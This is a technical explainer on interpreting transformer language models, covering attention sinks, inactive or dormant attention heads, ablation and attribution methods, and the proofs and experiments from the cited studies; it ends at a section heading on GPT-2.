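# Separating default activity from meaningful computation when interpreting neural networks

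## How transformers pass information along and how researchers test their parts

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Researchers record the network's activations, the numbers it computes along the way, and look for those that account for a particular behaviour. This is difficult partly because many activations hardly change with the input. In most large language models, a handful of activations are thousands of times larger than the rest on nearly any text, and many components put most of their weight on the first item of the text regardless of its content. Default activity is whatever is present across inputs and does not depend on the task under study. Some of it has no effect, some carries information, and some carries none but still matters because the rest of the network depends on it. Researchers who mistake default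 activity for computation about the task will credit the wrong parts of the network, but subtracting it without checking may remove something the network needs. Neuroscientists have a related problem, and have argued for decades about what to subtract from a brain scan and whether a resting brain is a fair baseline.

Most research on language models concerns transformers, the type of network that nearly all of them use. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) proposed the design for machine translation, and later language models have kept its main parts. Researchers usually test models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama family, because anyone can record and alter their activations. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) describe the Llama architecture in detail and note that other open models, including Qwen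 and Mistral, borrow much of it.

### Tokens and the residual stream

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3 8B's vocabulary has 128,256 entries. Many models also place a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before the text. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers.

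From there on the model keeps one running vector for each token position. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. A layer has two blocks, an attention block and a feed-forward block. If $a_k$ and $m_k$ stand for what these two blocks add in layer $k$, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

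$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the vector from the lookup table. Much of interpretability rests on this sum, because it lets researchers ask what each component added. It also means that nothing disappears from the stream by itself. Whatever one layer adds stays until another layer adds its negative.

After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at each position into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The model then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

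### One attention head, step by step

Attention is the only operation that moves information from one position to another. Each attention block contains several heads, which run in parallel and independently add their outputs to the stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all.

At position $i$, an attention head multiplies $x_i$, a rescaled copy of the residual stream at that position, by a learned matrix to get a query vector, $q_i = W_Q x_i$. It uses two other learned matrices to compute a key vector, $k_j = W_K x_j$, and a value vector, $v_j = W_V x_j$, at every position $j$. These vectors have far fewer entries than the residual stream at each position, often 64 or 128.

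The dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$ gives a score for how well the two match. The head divides each score by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. Vaswani and colleagues added this division because dot products of long vectors tend to be large: if the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the product has variance $d$. They suspected that such large scores would leave gradients too small to train on. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

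$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}.$$

The sum stops at position $i$ because the model masks out all later positions. Without the mask, the model could copy the next token during training instead of predicting it. Saying that a head "attends to" a token means only that its attention weight on that token is large.

Last, the head averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$:

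$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j.$$

Matrix multiplication is linear, so each token $j$ contributes a separate term, $\alpha_{ij} W_O v_j$. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two parts of this term are separable. Queries and keys determine which tokens the head takes information from, while the value and output matrices determine what information it takes and how it is represented in the residual stream. A token can therefore have a very large attention weight and a value vector close to zero.

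The weights at each position are positive and sum to one, so a head must always attend to something. Suppose a head gives three tokens scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If none of the tokens is useful and all the scores fall by ten, to −8, −9 and −10, the weights stay the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers*, that the sum-to-one constraint forces a head to distribute its attention even when the context contains no relevant key. A head can still produce a small output, but only by giving the weight to tokens whose value vectors are short or cancel one another.

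At the first position, the mask lets each head attend only to the token itself, so every head gives it a weight of exactly one. If that token is the BOS marker, everything the model computes at this position, including the residual stream at every layer, is the same for every prompt, because the token and the model's matrices are the same.

### The feed-forward block and RMS normalisation

The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix to get a vector typically three or four times as long, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies the result by another matrix to return it to the original length, and adds it to the stream. (Llama uses a gated version, which computes two of these longer vectors and multiplies them entry by entry.) *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods,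 describes a rough division of labour in which attention routes and combines information across positions, while feed-forward blocks often transform features and retrieve stored facts.

Before either block computes anything, root-mean-square (RMS) normalisation rescales its input:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d_{\text{model}}}\, \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert},$$

where $d_{\text{model}}$ is the number of entries in $h$ and $\lVert h \rVert$ is its length. Every vector comes out equally long, and only its direction is left. (Real models also multiply each entry by a learned factor, which the next matrix can absorb.) The rescaling affects only the copy that goes into the block. The stream itself keeps its size, so a very large number can sit in it for many layers while each block receives a version of moderate length.

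### How researchers test the parts

The method that takes the least computation is to look at an attention map, a picture of one head's weights on one text. The map is a square grid, and row $i$ shows how position $i$ divides its attention among the columns. Each row sums to one, and the mask leaves the upper right half of the grid empty. Vaswani and colleagues hoped that attention would make models easier to interpret, and after inspecting maps from their translation model, they reported that many heads seemed to follow the syntax and meaning of the sentences. Others soon disputed whether attention weights explain a model's output at all, a debate that Barez and colleagues trace to 2019. Researchers still use the maps widely because drawing one takes a single run of the model.

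Ablation is more demanding, because it intervenes. It means replacing a component's output with a reference value, which stands for "absent", and measuring the change in what the model does. With $M$ as some measure of performance, such as the gap between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one, the effect of a component on a given input is

$$s = M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{run with the replacement}).$$

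The reference value may be zero, an average, or the component's own output on a different input, and the choice can change the finding.

Researchers often use ablation to find or check a circuit, which is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. A well-known example comes from the small two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied. One head copies information about each token to the next position. A head in the next layer uses this information to continue repeated sequences, so that after A B C A B it attends to the C and makes another C more likely. Researchers test a circuit by ablating it to check that the behaviour gets worse, and by ablating everything outside it to check that the behaviour remains, and both tests need a reference value for the ablated components.

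Ablating the parts of a large model one by one takes a great many runs. Attribution, which divides the credit for an output among the inputs or the internal components, can be far cheaper. One common approach multiplies the gradient of $M$, meaning how fast $M$ changes as an activation $h$ changes, by the distance between that activation and its reference value $\tilde{h}$:

$$s \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h} \cdot (h - \tilde{h}).$$

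This is a linear estimate of what ablation would have found. A version called edge attribution patching scores every connection in the network with two forward runs and one backward run, while the exact method needs a new run for each connection. The estimate can miss nonlinear effects and interactions between components. Attribution to the input is also limited, as Barez and colleagues point out, because it can show which words influenced a prediction but not how the model used them.

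### A map with one bright column

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, plotted the attention maps of two randomly chosen heads from Llama 3.1 8B. Both heads put most of their attention weight on the first token of the text at position after position, regardless of the token there.

The pattern extends beyond these two heads. Averaged over all layers, heads and positions on a sample of web text, the first token received 0.708 of the attention. If every position had spread its attention evenly, the first token of a 500-token text would have received about 0.014. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of the attention on a typical prompt went to the BOS token in the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, which has 16,128 heads. Researchers call a position that draws attention like this an attention sink, a term that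 doesn't imply a particular function.

A head's output depends on both the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ and the value vectors, but an attention map shows only the weights. A map with nearly all its weight in the first column therefore does not establish that the first token matters much to the output. If the first token has a weight of 0.95 and a value vector of length 0.1, its term in the sum has length 0.095. A token with a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 4 adds a term of length 0.2, about twice as much. Something similar happens in practice. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone took the size and direction of the value vectors into account, the first token's share fell from 0.708 to 0.142. If the first token is the BOS marker, the head cannot get any information about the text from it, because the stream at that position is the same for every text.

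Dismissing the head would be just as hasty. In Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, Barbero and colleagues examined a first-layer head that attends to the BOS token unless the previous token is an apostrophe, in which case its attention shifts sharply to the apostrophe. On a text without apostrophes, this head's map would be one bright column and would not show the second behavior. Also, 0.142 is not zero. A vector that a head adds at nearly every position, on nearly every text, gives later layers no information about the particular text, but training may have adjusted those layers to work with it present. Removing it could then cause errors, just as dropping the intercept from a fitted regression line makes its predictions wrong.

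An attention map shows only where one head's weights went on one text. The head may have done nothing, added a constant that the model needs, or, in a model without a BOS marker, passed along information about the first word. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to look at the value vectors, the same head on other texts, and what happens to the model's output when the head's contribution is removed.

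## What it means for a part of a network to do nothing

Researchers who say that a component does nothing may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. The component may be inactive, with an output close to zero on the current input. It may be constant, with the same output on every input. It may be uninformative, meaning that its output doesn't vary with whatever the task depends on, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Or it may be dispensable, meaning that removing it doesn't change the model's behaviour.

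### A mean plus a deviation

Splitting the output into two parts makes the differences easier to see. Let $o(x)$ be the vector that a component adds to the residual stream on input $x$, and let $m$ be the average of that vector over some reference set of inputs. Then

$$o(x) = m + d(x),$$

where the deviation $d(x)$ averages to zero over the set. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of attention heads in reasoning models, use this split to explain why methods of ablation disagree: replacing the output with zero removes both parts, while replacing it with its mean removes only $d(x)$.

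A component is inactive on $x$ if $m + d(x)$ is close to zero. It is constant if $d(x)$ is zero for every $x$ in the reference set. It is uninformative about a variable $T$ if $d(x)$ has the same distribution for every value of $T$, though $d(x)$ may vary a great deal with other things. It is dispensable if the ablation effect $s$ is close to zero, which depends on the performance measure, the reference value and the rest of the network as well as on $o(x)$.

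A component whose output is exactly zero on every input satisfies all four definitions. Real components only come close to this, and then the size of the output and its variation can give different answers about whether the component does nothing. Suppose a component adds the vector (10, 0.1) when the subject is singular and (10, −0.1) when it is plural. If the reference set contains as many singular subjects as plural ones, the mean is (10, 0), and each output's deviation from it is only 1% as long as the mean. The component would look constant on most plots, but a later layer could use the second coordinate to determine without error whether the subject is singular or plural.

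The choice of reference set matters too. A head that responds only to computer code is constant on a set of newspaper articles.

### Cases where the claims come apart

The first-layer head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes shows how a head can be inactive nearly all the time and still be informative. To simplify, suppose that one token in a hundred follows an apostrophe, and that the head adds a vector $u$ there and nothing anywhere else. Its mean output is then $0.01u$, and its deviation from that mean is $0.99u$ after an apostrophe and $-0.01u$ at other positions. Even an output of zero is evidence that the previous token was not an apostrophe. Removing the head because its average output is small would remove its response to apostrophes.

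A component that carries no information about the input can still matter to the model. Suppose it adds the same vector of length 50 on every input, and everything else in the stream has length 10 and is perpendicular to that vector. RMS normalisation rescales the whole stream to a fixed length. The stream's length is about 51 with the constant vector and 10 without it, so removing the vector makes everything else reach the next block at about five times its usual size. The block's weights don't suit inputs of that size, so the model may well fail.

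Something similar happens in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found that some sinks add a substantial vector to many patches at once. Setting these sinks' value vectors to zero changed the model's final representations considerably. Replacing each value vector with the head's average sink value, or with the sink value from another image, had a much smaller effect than inserting an ordinary value vector. So most of what these heads add is the same for every image, but the network still depends on it.

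Components can also be dispensable one at a time but not together. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), a transformer had an accuracy of 0.843 on a probe task. Zeroing each of four first-layer heads separately reduced this to 0.831, 0.807, 0.772 and 0.596. Three of the four therefore look minor, but zeroing all four left an accuracy of 0.151, close to the 0.129 that remained after zeroing all 16 heads in the layer. The separate losses add up to 0.37, while the joint loss was 0.69. As a control, zeroing four other heads from the same layer left accuracy at 0.847.

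The same experiment shows how much the result depends on which behaviour researchers measure. The model's loss on ordinary text was 1.706 with nothing removed, 1.823 without the four heads and 1.802 without the four controls. Someone who looked only at this loss would have found little difference between the two groups.

Such findings also do not transfer reliably from one model to another. Park and colleagues zeroed between five and ten heads identified from a circuit for trivia questions. In a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, this reduced scores on all four of their mathematics and science benchmarks to zero. In a 7-billion-parameter model from the same series, the equivalent ablation lowered the score on one mathematics competition from 81.9 to 79.5 and raised the score on another from 40.0 to 50.0. The zeros on every benchmark suggest that the ablation broke the smaller model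 in some general way. Removing a large mean output could do that, although Park and colleagues did not test this explanation. They treat large drops only as evidence that the model needs the heads when the alternative is to remove them completely.

### When a sink's value vector has to be short

If a head puts nearly all its attention on one token and still outputs almost nothing, that token's value vector must be short. Fesser and colleagues prove a bound on how long it can be. They call position $s$ an $\epsilon$-sink for a set of positions if each of them gives $s$ an attention weight of at least $1-\epsilon$. Suppose the head's output at all of these positions has length at most $\delta$, and let $V_{\max}$ be the length of the longest value vector, with the values measured in the same space as the output. Then

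$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}.$$

To prove the bound, we split the output at position $i$ into $\alpha_{is} v_s + r_i$, where $r_i$ is the combined contribution of all the other tokens. Those tokens share at most $\epsilon$ of the weight, and none has a value vector longer than $V_{\max}$, so $r_i$ has length at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$. The sink's term, $\alpha_{is} v_s$, equals the output minus $r_i$, so its length is at most $\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}$. Since $\alpha_{is}$ is at least $1-\epsilon$, dividing by $1-\epsilon$ gives the bound.

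If $\epsilon = 0.05$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $V_{\max} = 1$, the bound is 0.15 / 0.95, or about 0.16. Suppose a head puts at least 95% of its attention on one token, and its output is at most a tenth as long as the longest value vector. That token's value vector must then be less than a sixth as long as the longest, because the other tokens have too little weight to cancel a larger contribution.

The bound weakens quickly as attention spreads out. It is 0.57 when at least 70% of the attention is on the sink, and at 55% it reaches 1 and no longer rules anything out. If a head divides its attention evenly between two tokens with opposite value vectors, its output is zero however long those vectors are.

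In *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) prove a lemma that shows when a small output requires a sink. Suppose one token has a value vector of length at most $c_0$, while every other value vector has a component of at least $c_1$ in some shared direction. If the head's output has length at most $\delta$, with $\delta < c_1$, the token with the short value vector must receive a weight of at least $(c_1-\delta)/(c_0+c_1)$. With $c_0 = 0.1$, $c_1 = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this minimum weight is 0.82. The shared direction is a strong assumption, since it prevents the other value vectors from cancelling one another. The lemma also assumes that the output is small, so it can't show that a head with a strong sink is inactive.

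Fesser and colleagues also trained a small single-head model on a task in which adding nothing is sometimes correct. Each input was a sequence of 32 positions. At some positions the correct output was the input itself, so the head had to add nothing, and at others it was zero, so the head had to cancel the input. The first position held a fixed token that the head could use as a sink. After training, positions that needed no change gave this token 99.3% of their attention, and the others gave it 1.2%. The token's value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with an average of 7.87 for ordinary tokens.

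Setting that value vector to exactly zero left the model's mean squared error at 0.0187, while replacing it with an ordinary value vector raised the error to 0.50. Blocking attention to the sink instead, and redistributing its weight among the other tokens, raised the error to 0.14. The model therefore had to be able to attend to the sink to keep its error low, even though the sink's contents were dispensable.

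### How many heads are inactive

*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest direct test of how common inactive heads are in language models. It compares 12 ways of identifying such heads, then zeroes the heads each one picks out and measures how far accuracy falls.

Six of the 12 scores are basic measurements of a head on one text. In the table, $N$ is the number of tokens and $z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$ is the head's output at position $i$ before multiplication by the output matrix. The entropy $H$ is low when a position concentrates its attention on a few tokens.

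| Score | Formula | Sign of inactivity |
|---|---|---|
| First-token attention | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \alpha_{i1}$ | high |
| Attention entropy | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i H(\alpha_i)$ | low |
| First-token value norm | $\lVert v_1 \rVert$ | low |
| Average value norm | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert v_i \rVert$ | low |
| Last-token output norm | $\lVert z_N \rVert$ | low |
| Average output norm | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert z_i \rVert$ | low |

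The other six divide each of these by its average over all heads in the same layer, because typical lengths differ widely between layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, a value norm of 1.0 can be the largest in the first layer and the smallest in the last.

The study covered 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Some were base models and others were further trained to follow instructions. The main benchmark was MMLU, a set of 14,042 four-choice questions on 57 subjects. For each score, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set seven thresholds, chosen to select between 0% and 30% of a model's heads on MMLU. They scored every head separately on each question and zeroed all the heads beyond the threshold at once, so the ablated heads varied by question.

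They then measured what percentage of heads they could zero, on average, while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original model's. First-token attention, which earlier researchers had used to identify dormant heads, let them zero 4.61%. The best of the other 11 scores let them zero 12.18%. That average covered a range from 5.76% in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B to 20.60% in one version of OLMo-2 7B. The averages were higher on two other multiple-choice benchmarks: 21.38% on PIQA, which tests physical common sense, and 14.45% on WinoGrande, which tests what pronouns refer to.

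The 12.18% is somewhat optimistic because it uses whichever score worked best for each model, and no single score reached it across all 14. The most consistent score was the average output norm relative to the rest of the layer. When the scores were ranked by how well accuracy held up across the thresholds, it came first for eight models and in the top three for 13. Multiplying by the output matrix before measuring the norm made little difference in the three models tested, changing the average share of heads that could be zeroed from 8.60% to 8.29%.

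First-token attention did worst on the OLMo-2 models. With this score, only 0.42% of heads could be zeroed in the base version, against 8.34% with the best alternative. In a fine-tuned version, the figures were 1.70% and 18.95%. One reason is that the score misses heads that attend to sinks other than the first token. OLMo-2 7B uses two sink tokens, and Qwen2.5 7B tends to use the second token of the text. The score also picks out heads that attend strongly to the first token but whose outputs are not small.

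These errors affect more than a few borderline heads. On Llama 3.1 8B, each score was set to pick out about 10% of heads on a sample of web text. First-token attention picked out fewer than 19% of the heads chosen by each of the other scores, excluding its own layer-relative version. Choosing heads at random would have given about 10%.

The threshold for first-token attention also transfers poorly between datasets. Picking out 15% of the heads in the instruction-tuned OLMo-2 7B required a threshold of 0.077 on MMLU, 0.109 on WinoGrande and 0.265 on PIQA. At the MMLU threshold, a head that gives 8% of its attention to the first token counts as inactive, though it is hardly an attention sink. The MMLU prompts contained worked examples and ran to about 3,000 tokens, and first-token attention tends to fall as the text gets longer. The thresholds for the layer-relative output norm varied less,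 at 0.457 on MMLU, 0.473 on WinoGrande and 0.435 on PIQA.

The remaining scores also fail in some cases. Low entropy can indicate a sink, but a head that copies from one relevant token has low entropy too. Entropy was not the best score for any model on any of the three benchmarks. A short value vector at the first token has little effect unless the head attends to that token. The average value norm can miss a head that gives nearly all its attention to a token with a short value vector if most of the head's value vectors are of ordinary length.

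Still, first-token attention beat all the alternatives on MMLU for three models, including Qwen2.5 14B, which does use the first token as its sink. This score can work well when the sink is the first token.

Even the output norm measures only whether a head is inactive. A head that adds the same large vector on every input counts as active because its norm is high, but its output carries no information about the input. The norm also depends on the text. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fed OLMo-2 progressively longer pieces of three documents, the share of inactive heads fluctuated at first and then settled. "Inactive" therefore describes a head on a particular input, and 12% is not the share of heads that someone could permanently delete from a model.

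In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tried deleting attention heads permanently. They ranked heads by how much attention they gave to the BOS token on MMLU questions. In the three models they tested this way, removing any one of the highest-ranked heads barely changed MMLU accuracy. When they removed the top 12.5% of heads together, Qwen3 4B's accuracy fell only from 0.701 to 0.690 on MMLU, but from 0.861 to 0.317 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The damage was smaller in Gemma 3 12B, where GSM8K accuracy fell from 0.715 to 0.667.

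MMLU may have been too easy a test of whether heads are dispensable. Researchers need only the model's probabilities after a single run to score a multiple-choice answer, whereas a GSM8K solution takes many tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, who tested only multiple-choice questions, warn that zeroing one wrongly identified head can ruin the rest of a generated text. Sok and colleagues chose the heads by their behaviour on MMLU, so a simpler explanation may be that some were inactive on those questions but active during arithmetic.

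## How attention sinks let a head switch off

A head that is inactive on multiple-choice questions and active during arithmetic must have some way to switch between the two states. A long-standing explanation is that it uses attention sinks, putting its attention on a token with a short value vector when the head has nothing to add.

### From BERT's separator token to the attention sink

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) proposed this explanation in *What Does BERT Look At?*, before the term "attention sink" existed. They studied BERT, an earlier Google transformer that reads text in both directions. Its input contains a separator token after each passage. On 1,000 samples from Wikipedia, more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separators. Each sample had two separators among up to 128 tokens, so evenly spread attention would have given them about 1/64 of the total.

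Clark and colleagues speculated that attention to the separator works as a no-op when a head's function doesn't apply. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy. In that head, words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator. It seems less likely that the separator collects a summary of the passage for other heads to read. If it did, heads should attend broadly over the passage when they process the separator, but more than 90% of their attention there went to the separators themselves.

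"What Does BERT Look At?" also measured the gradient of BERT's loss with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, the gradients for the separator were very small. The gradient for the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the dot product of $W_O v_j$ with the gradient for the head's output, so a small value suggests that the separator's value vector is short or points in a direction that hardly matters. This supports the idea that attending to the separator is a no-op, but less directly than it may seem to, because the calculation treats each weight as if it could change alone. In a real head, any weight that leaves the separator goes to other tokens, whose value vectors may be much longer.

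In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) examined value vectors while trying to store a network's activations as 8-bit numbers, which is hard when a few activations are far larger than the rest. In the last layers of BERT, over 97% of these outliers occurred at separators, full stops and commas. A head associated with the outliers gave nearly all its attention to the same tokens, whose value vectors were small, so its output was close to zero. On other inputs, the head moved part of its attention to ordinary words and updated only some positions. A small vision transformer behaved similarly, with uninformative background patches in place of punctuation, although their value vectors were not as close to zero.

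Xiao, Tian and colleagues named attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They wanted language models to process endless text without storing the keys and values of every past token. Keeping only the most recent ones failed badly. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 5,158 when it kept the last 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it kept the first four and the last 1,020. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their content. Xiao and colleagues attributed the sinks to the constraint that attention weights sum to one, and argued that the first tokens easily become sinks in training because every later position can attend to them.

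### A gate made from softmax

Suppose a head can attend to a sink and three ordinary tokens, A, B and C. The sink has a score of 6, and the ordinary tokens each have a score of 0 until a trigger raises A's score to 10.

| | Sink | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores without the trigger | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weights | 99.3% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Scores with the trigger | 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
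| Attention weights | 1.8% | 98.2% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The sink's score is the same with or without the trigger, higher than the scores of tokens that match the query poorly and lower than the score of one that matches well. If the sink's value vector is zero and the other three tokens' value vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, the head's output has length 0.004 without the trigger and 0.98 with it. Without a sink, the three tokens would each get a third of the attention when there was no trigger, and the head would add an average of irrelevant tokens, with length 0.58, to the residual stream.

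The general case takes only a little algebra. Let $s$ be the sink's score at some position, let $c_j$ be the scores of the other tokens, and let $Z = \sum_j e^{c_j}$. If the sink were absent, token $j$ would have the weight $\beta_j = e^{c_j}/Z$. With the sink present, the weighted average of the value vectors is

$$(1-g)\,v_{\text{sink}} + g \sum_j \beta_j v_j, \qquad g = \frac{Z}{Z + e^{s}}.$$

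When $v_{\text{sink}}$ is close to zero, the first term is negligible. The head's output is then ordinary attention over the rest of the text, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, so the sink acts as a gate. The gate can also be written as $g = \sigma(\ln Z - s)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. In the example, the trigger raises $\ln Z$ from 1.1 to 10.0 while $s$ stays at 6, so $g$ rises from 0.007 to 0.98.

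The gate can also be partly open, as in the BERT heads that updated some positions and not others. *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* says that sinks modulate the outputs of heads and reports that they bias individual heads towards short-range dependencies. If the sink's value vector is not close to zero, the head still adds a fixed vector when the gate is closed.

This formula helps explain why Llama 2 failed when it lost its first tokens. Discarding the sink sets $g$ to 1 in every head that was using it. In the example, the weight on each ordinary token would rise from 0.25% to 33%. Heads that had been adding almost nothing would then add a mixture of the remaining tokens' value vectors.

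It also implies that a sink needs a higher score in a longer text to keep the gate equally closed. If all $n$ ordinary tokens have a score of 0, then $g = n/(n + e^s)$. With a sink score of 6, the gate is almost shut for three tokens but half open for about 400. To keep $g$ at 1% with 1,000 tokens, the sink needs a score of about 11.5. Barbero and colleagues note that heads which switch between two modes in this way eventually lose sharpness as the context grows.

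### Heads with two modes

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) tested whether heads learn this arrangement by training small transformers on an artificial language with 64 characters. After most characters, the next one depends only on the current one, with probabilities taken from Shakespeare. Three characters ("t", "e" and the space) are triggers, each followed by a copy of the character just before it. A network can learn the first rule without attention but needs attention for the second, because it has to look back one position.

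In a transformer with one layer and one head, the head attended to the preceding character at triggers. Everywhere else it attended to the BOS token, which had the shortest value vector. Zeroing the head left predictions after ordinary characters as good as before, but made predictions after triggers worse than random guessing. Guo and colleagues call a head dormant when it adds little at the current position and active when it adds a lot, so this head was dormant except at triggers.

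Both kinds of prediction were close to optimal within 1,000 training steps, but the sink kept growing as the BOS token's score rose and its value vector shrank. Guo and colleagues explain this as mutual reinforcement. When the BOS token's value vector is short, giving it more attention reduces interference from other tokens, so training raises its score. Once the BOS token has most of the attention, any part of its value vector that distorts the predictions does more harm, so training removes that part. In a simplified version of the model, they proved that the score grows in proportion to the logarithm of training time, so its growth slows but never stops.

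The same analysis also allows optimal solutions without a strong sink, in which the BOS token has a low score and a value vector that cancels the combined contribution of the other tokens. These solutions depend on the simplifying assumption that every text contains the same number of each character. If the counts vary, so does the combined contribution, and a single fixed vector can't cancel it in every text. The models that Guo and colleagues trained ended up with strong sinks.

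Guo and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in real language models. A head in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B attends mostly to the first token on Wikipedia articles, but spreads its attention in varied patterns on computer code from GitHub. Zeroing the head made the model clearly worse at predicting code and had little effect on Wikipedia text. Together, the attention maps and the intervention on both kinds of text are good evidence that this one head switches off. They chose it because its trigger was easy to interpret, and say that many other heads depend on context in similar ways.

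They also followed the training of OLMo 7B through its released checkpoints. In layer 24, the share of attention on the first token and a full stop rose quickly to over 90%, while the value vectors of those two tokens became much shorter than those of other tokens. This matches the small model's behavior, though the measurements come from a single text of two short sentences.

The head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes is another case. Barbero and colleagues measured its value vectors on a sample text and found that the BOS token had the shortest and the apostrophe had the longest. They compare the head to an if-else statement, because it adds very little by default and a great deal when it responds to an apostrophe.

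Examining a few selected heads doesn't show how common switching off is. Barbero and colleagues found that about 80% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B form strong sinks, whereas Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could safely zero only about 12% of heads. These figures aren't directly comparable because the models differ greatly in size, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many heads with strong sinks are either only partly switched off or add something useful from the sink itself.

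### When a softmax head must have a sink

Ran-Milo (2026) proves in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that a softmax transformer needs sinks to solve one kind of task. On other tasks, models might develop sinks simply because training happens to favour them.

Each input in this task is a sequence of vectors. The first is a fixed BOS vector, and one of the others is marked as a trigger. Every vector except the BOS also has several content coordinates, drawn at random from a continuous distribution. At the trigger, the model has to output the average of all the vectors so far, including the trigger but not the BOS. At every other position, it has to output zero. Like the apostrophe head, the model has to collect information when a condition holds and otherwise do nothing.

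The theorem applies to models with a single softmax attention layer, where a model's error is its largest error at any position on any input. For any small $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level $\eta$ such that every model with error at most $\eta$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the inputs, puts at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention on the BOS token at every position except the trigger. As the error approaches zero, the sink must therefore take nearly all the attention at these positions.

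The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an accurate model leaves a fixed share of its attention on ordinary tokens at positions where the output should be zero.

1. Adding tokens to a sequence can only lower the weights of those already there. The argument can therefore move to very short sequences, where there is little else to cancel an ordinary token's contribution. That contribution must then be nearly zero.
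2. The token's weight is not small, so its value vector must be. This has to hold for a whole set of tokens that occur with positive probability.
3. Because the content is continuous, this set contains two tokens that differ noticeably in one coordinate and agree in the rest.
4. Place each of these in turn between the BOS token and a trigger. The correct outputs differ by half the difference between the two tokens, but both tokens' value vectors are nearly zero. The model can still change how much weight it gives to the trigger, but that moves the output along only one direction, and the differing coordinate can be chosen so that this is not enough. The model must therefore be wrong on at least one of the two sequences.

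Ordinary tokens need informative value vectors because the head must output their content at the trigger. That content is random, so their contributions won't reliably cancel. The head can shorten only the BOS token's value vector without losing information.

Ran-Milo also shows that the task does not require a sink if the attention weights can sum to zero. ReLU attention replaces softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Here the weights are also divided by the number of positions so far. A single layer of ReLU attention can solve the task exactly without attending to the BOS token. It gives every token a weight of zero except at the trigger, where it gives the tokens equal positive weights. The proof for softmax also holds for any attention mechanism in which the weights always sum to at least some positive constant and adding a token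 never increases the weight of another, so the result does not depend on the exponential function.

Experiments on sequences of 16 vectors matched the theory. A trained softmax model gave the BOS token nearly all its attention at positions other than the trigger, with almost no variation over 1,000 test inputs. A ReLU model was about as accurate and gave the BOS token almost no attention.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Real language models have to be accurate on average, not on every possible input, and later layers might correct a small unwanted output. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position. In a trained model with four layers of four heads each, one head in the last layer put almost no attention on the BOS token, while other heads had strong sinks. The theorem makes it reasonable to expect sinks in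 heads that respond to triggers, but it can't establish that any particular sink in a language model exists for this reason.

### How GPT-2 builds its sink

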